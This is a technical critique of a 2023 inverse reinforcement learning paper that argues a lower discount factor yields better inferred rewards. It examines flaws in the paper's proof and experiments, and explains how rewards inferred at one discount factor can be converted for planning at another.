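An observer who knows the demonstrator's discount factor may still want to use a lower one. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) argue that with few demonstrations, a lower γ gives rewards whose best policy is closer to the demonstrator's. Earlier researchers had shortened the horizon to save computing time, but they expected this to produce worse policies.

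Jiang and colleagues made a similar argument about planning with known rewards and uncertain transition probabilities. Here the program is given the transition probabilities and has to infer the rewards from what the demonstrator does in some states. It infers them using a discount factor γ, then computes the best policy for those rewards at the same γ. The planning loss is again how far this policy falls short of the best one, both evaluated with the true rewards and the demonstrator's own discount factor, γ*.

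### The bound and its two terms

Suppose the demonstrator always acts optimally and always takes the same action in the same state. Let N be the number of recorded state-action pairs, |S| the number of states, R_max the largest reward, and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. Xu and colleagues state that for γ up to γ*, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(γ* − γ)R_max/((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √( log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N) )

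As in Jiang and colleagues' bound, the first term, the error from using a shorter horizon, falls as γ rises, while the second, the error from limited data, grows. The sum can therefore be lowest at a γ below γ*.

The proof gets these terms by changing first the discount factor and then the rewards. Changing the discount factor from γ* to γ changes the value of any policy by at most the first term. Planning at γ with rewards that are wrong by at most e then lowers the value by at most 2e/(1 − γ). This part of the proof is sound, so a shorter horizon does limit the loss from a given reward error. It is harder to show how large the reward error is.

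### How far the inferred rewards are from the true ones

Xu and colleagues first describe all rewards that are compatible with the demonstrator's policy. Choose any value V(s) for each state and any penalty ζ(s, a) of at least 0 for each action the demonstrator doesn't take. The compatible rewards are

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] for the demonstrator's action

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] − ζ(s, a) for every other action

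V is then the demonstrator's value function, and ζ(s, a) is how much worse an action is than the demonstrator's choice.

Next, they compare the reward functions compatible with the true policy to those compatible with a policy estimated from the data. They conclude that some reward function compatible with the estimated policy is close to the true reward function. The two differ by at most ζ, and only where the estimated policy takes an action that the demonstrator never would.

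This conclusion does not account for the change in discount factor. The proof inverts a matrix that has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state, and such a matrix has no inverse when there is more than one action. The café is a counterexample. Its usual policy is optimal at γ* = 0.9, but when γ is below 2/7, always serving is optimal under the true rewards. At γ = 0.1, an observer who knows the whole policy must still change at least one reward by about 0.31 to make that policy optimal, whereas the theorem implies that no change is necessary.

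Another difficulty is that the theorem concerns the compatible rewards closest to the truth, which the program can't identify. In the later version of the proof, the estimated policy copies the demonstrator's action in every recorded state and leaves the other states blank. It therefore contains no wrong actions, so the error in the theorem is zero even after a single demonstration. The true rewards are compatible with that demonstration, but so are countless others. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rewards an algorithm picks may not satisfy the bound between the two sets.

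The last step is to show that the error shrinks as N grows. The appendix uses McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far a quantity computed from independent samples is likely to be from its average. But the bound it derives is proportional to √N, while the theorem needs one proportional to 1/√N. Xu and colleagues reply that large errors still become less likely with more data. For a fixed δ, however, their bound gets looser as N grows, so the appendix does not prove the theorem as stated.

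### Whether more policies can be optimal at a higher γ

Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of a lower γ to protection against overfitting. They claim that only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, that the number of policies that can be optimal never falls as γ rises, and that this number can reach at least (|A| − 1)^(|S| − 1) × |S| when γ is close to 1, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. They allow rewards to depend on the action and require each state to have one action with a strictly higher immediate reward than the others.

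If that action can be any action, the count at γ = 0 is wrong. Any policy with a fixed action in each state is optimal at every γ, including 0, when the reward is 1 for the policy's action and 0 for all others, because the policy then earns the maximum reward on every step. All |A|^|S| such policies can therefore be optimal at γ = 0, and raising γ adds none.

The appendix gets a single policy by fixing in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Under this restriction, the number of possible policies does start at one and never falls as γ increases. But the observer would need to know these actions before seeing any demonstrations. In the café, she would have to know that serving from a clogged machine has a higher immediate reward than descaling it. This is known when the rewards are given, as in Jiang and colleagues' analysis, but in IRL the rewards still have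 to be inferred. The large count near γ = 1 also comes from a specially constructed task, in which the action with the highest immediate reward keeps the agent in the same state and every other action moves it to a random one.

Even if the number of policies stays fixed, the second term increases with γ because of the factor 1/(1 − γ)². For a 10 × 10 grid with nine actions, γ* = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, if all 9^100 policies are counted, the bound is lowest at γ = 0 until N exceeds about 1,800, or 18 records per square.

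Even this trade-off depends on a substitution in the proof. Xu and colleagues first show that ζ is at most R_max/(1 − γ*), but later they use R_max/(1 − γ). With the original limit and a constant number of policies, the bound is linear in the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so it is lowest at one of the endpoints, γ = 0 or γ = γ*. In the example, the minimum switches from one to the other at about 4.5 million records.

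It is still true that a shorter horizon magnifies a given reward error less. Overfitting may still explain why lower values of γ help, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

### What the experiments found

Xu and colleagues used four kinds of small task, with ten random versions of each. Two are gridworlds where goal squares have a reward of 1 and other squares have none. One is 10 × 10 with four goals, and the other is 15 × 15 with six. The other two kinds are 10 × 10 grids with ten colored objects. In the simpler one, an object's square has a reward of 3 or 1, depending on the object's color. In the other, a square's reward can be 1, 0 or −1, depending on how close it is to objects of each color. In every task, the agent has nine actions and a 10% chance of moving at random.

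They adapted Ng and Russell's linear program, with γ* = 0.99. For each data set, they tried 20 discount factors below γ*, inferred rewards from 80% of the recorded pairs, and kept the γ that gave the fewest wrong predictions of actions in the other 20%. They also adapted maximum-entropy IRL, where they varied the length of an undiscounted horizon whose true length was 20 steps. The final score was the number of states in which the program's action differed from the demonstrator's.

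With both methods, the best γ or horizon was below the true one in all four tasks and at every amount of data. Cross-validation worked almost as well as choosing γ using the demonstrator's action in every state, and it led to fewer errors than using the true value. Xu and colleagues plot the selected values and error counts but don't state the numbers.

The curves only partly fit the theorem. More data shrinks the second term, so the γ with the lowest bound should rise as data is added. In the experiments, the selected γ was high with the fewest demonstrations, fell sharply as more were added, and then rose gently. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data the estimate is poor at any γ, and a high γ at least lets the program extrapolate to nearby squares. That is plausible, but the bound implies that γ should be lowest when data is scarcest. The case for a much shorter horizon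 is therefore strongest with moderate amounts of data rather than the smallest amounts.

When the data covered most states, the linear program made few errors even at very low γ. A square's reward can then serve as a score for moving there, so the program can reproduce each choice almost independently of the others. This is close to behavioral cloning, which predicts actions without inferring rewards. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which cloning does well with data that covers most states.

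The setup could also favor shorter horizons because the linear program treats unseen states as dead ends while inferring rewards but uses the full transition probabilities to compute the policy. Suppose the demonstrator moves to square X instead of square Y, and the data include neither square. A reward of 1 at X and 0 at Y explains the move. If X leads only to empty squares and Y leads to a square where the robot can collect 1 forever, the computed policy goes to Y at γ = 0.99 but to X at γ = 0.1. The error at γ = 0.99 comes from inferring and planning with different models, and a low γ hides the difference between them.

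In the maximum-entropy experiments, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of recorded steps the same. With 100 steps, a horizon of 20 gives five demonstrations and a horizon of 5 gives 20, each from a new random starting square. The shorter horizon therefore also had more varied data. Someone with a fixed set of demonstrations would not get this benefit.

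Cross-validation is also crude when data is scarce. With ten recorded pairs, only two are held out, so each of the 20 candidates makes zero, one or two errors. Many candidates will tie, and the choice between them depends on the tie-breaking rule.

### Copying behavior and recovering rewards

The error count measures how well the program copies the demonstrator, not how much reward it loses. In the two-loop task, only one of nine states offers a choice, but choosing wrongly there at γ* = 0.99 loses nearly half the value. Conversely, if two moves lead to a goal equally quickly, picking the one the demonstrator didn't pick counts as an error but loses no reward.

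It is also weak evidence of whether the rewards are right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) notes that researchers typically judge an inferred reward by using it to compute a policy in a test environment and measuring how well that policy performs there. Xu and colleagues test on unseen states of the same small grid, with the same known transition probabilities, and every state can be reached from every other.

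Xu and colleagues propose learning γ together with the rewards, partly because an observer usually doesn't know how far ahead the demonstrator looks. But the selected γ shouldn't be read as an estimate of the demonstrator's patience. In their tests, the demonstrator's γ was always 0.99, and the value that worked best for the program was always lower.

### Reusing the rewards at a higher γ

A reward inferred at a low γ can fail when a planner uses it with a high γ, even in the same environment. Suppose a robot next to a goal can either wait or enter. Entering gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. At γ* = 0.9 the robot enters at once, so the square next to the goal has a value of 10. An observer who assumes γ = 0.5 can explain this choice with the compensating rewards described earlier, which add 0.4 times the value of the next state. The inferred reward is then 4 for each step of waiting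 and 10 for entering.

At γ = 0.5, waiting forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8, so the robot still enters. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 40, so a robot that plans with these rewards never enters. The inferred rewards already include some of the value of future steps, and a planner with a high γ counts that value again.

The gridworlds are unlikely to reveal this problem. The agent keeps receiving reward for as long as it stays at a goal, so the goals are the squares with the highest value, and the compensation pushes the agent toward them.

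If the observer knows γ*, the double counting has a simple remedy. Let r̂ be the inferred reward for arriving in a state and V̂ the best value under r̂ at γ. The converted reward is

r(s′) = r̂(s′) − (γ* − γ)V̂(s′)

This leaves r̂(s′) + γV̂(s′) equal to r(s′) + γ*V̂(s′), so the best policy at γ* is the one the program found at γ. In the example, the reward for waiting becomes 4 − 0.4 × 10 = 0 and the reward for entering stays at 10. Both match the true rewards.

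The conversion preserves the policy but can't correct wrong rewards. Yao and colleagues show that with the wrong γ, causal maximum-entropy IRL either finds no reward function that reproduces the demonstrator's policy or finds one that is unique up to a constant but may not be the true reward function.

How much a small error in γ matters is unsettled. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presumes that nearly equal discount factors lead to similar optimal policies. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in an observer's assumptions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Cross-validation over the range from 0 to 0.99 can also select a γ far from the true one.

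To test whether a lower γ gives better rewards, researchers could infer one reward function for each candidate γ from the same fixed recordings. They would then block some paths or change the transition probabilities, convert each reward function to γ*, and measure the true return of the resulting policies. If the lower γ produces higher returns only on the original map, it helps the program copy the demonstrator but doesn't improve the inferred rewards.

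The test should include a program that copies actions directly and one that keeps γ* but penalizes large rewards. Xu and colleagues removed Ng and Russell's penalty to isolate the effect of the horizon, but in Amit and colleagues' grid experiments on value estimation, an ordinary penalty worked about as well as a lower γ. Some demonstrators should also make occasional mistakes. A demonstrator who always takes the same optimal action leaves gaps in the data but adds no noise, so the existing experiments can't show whether a lower γ helps when the demonstrations contain errors.
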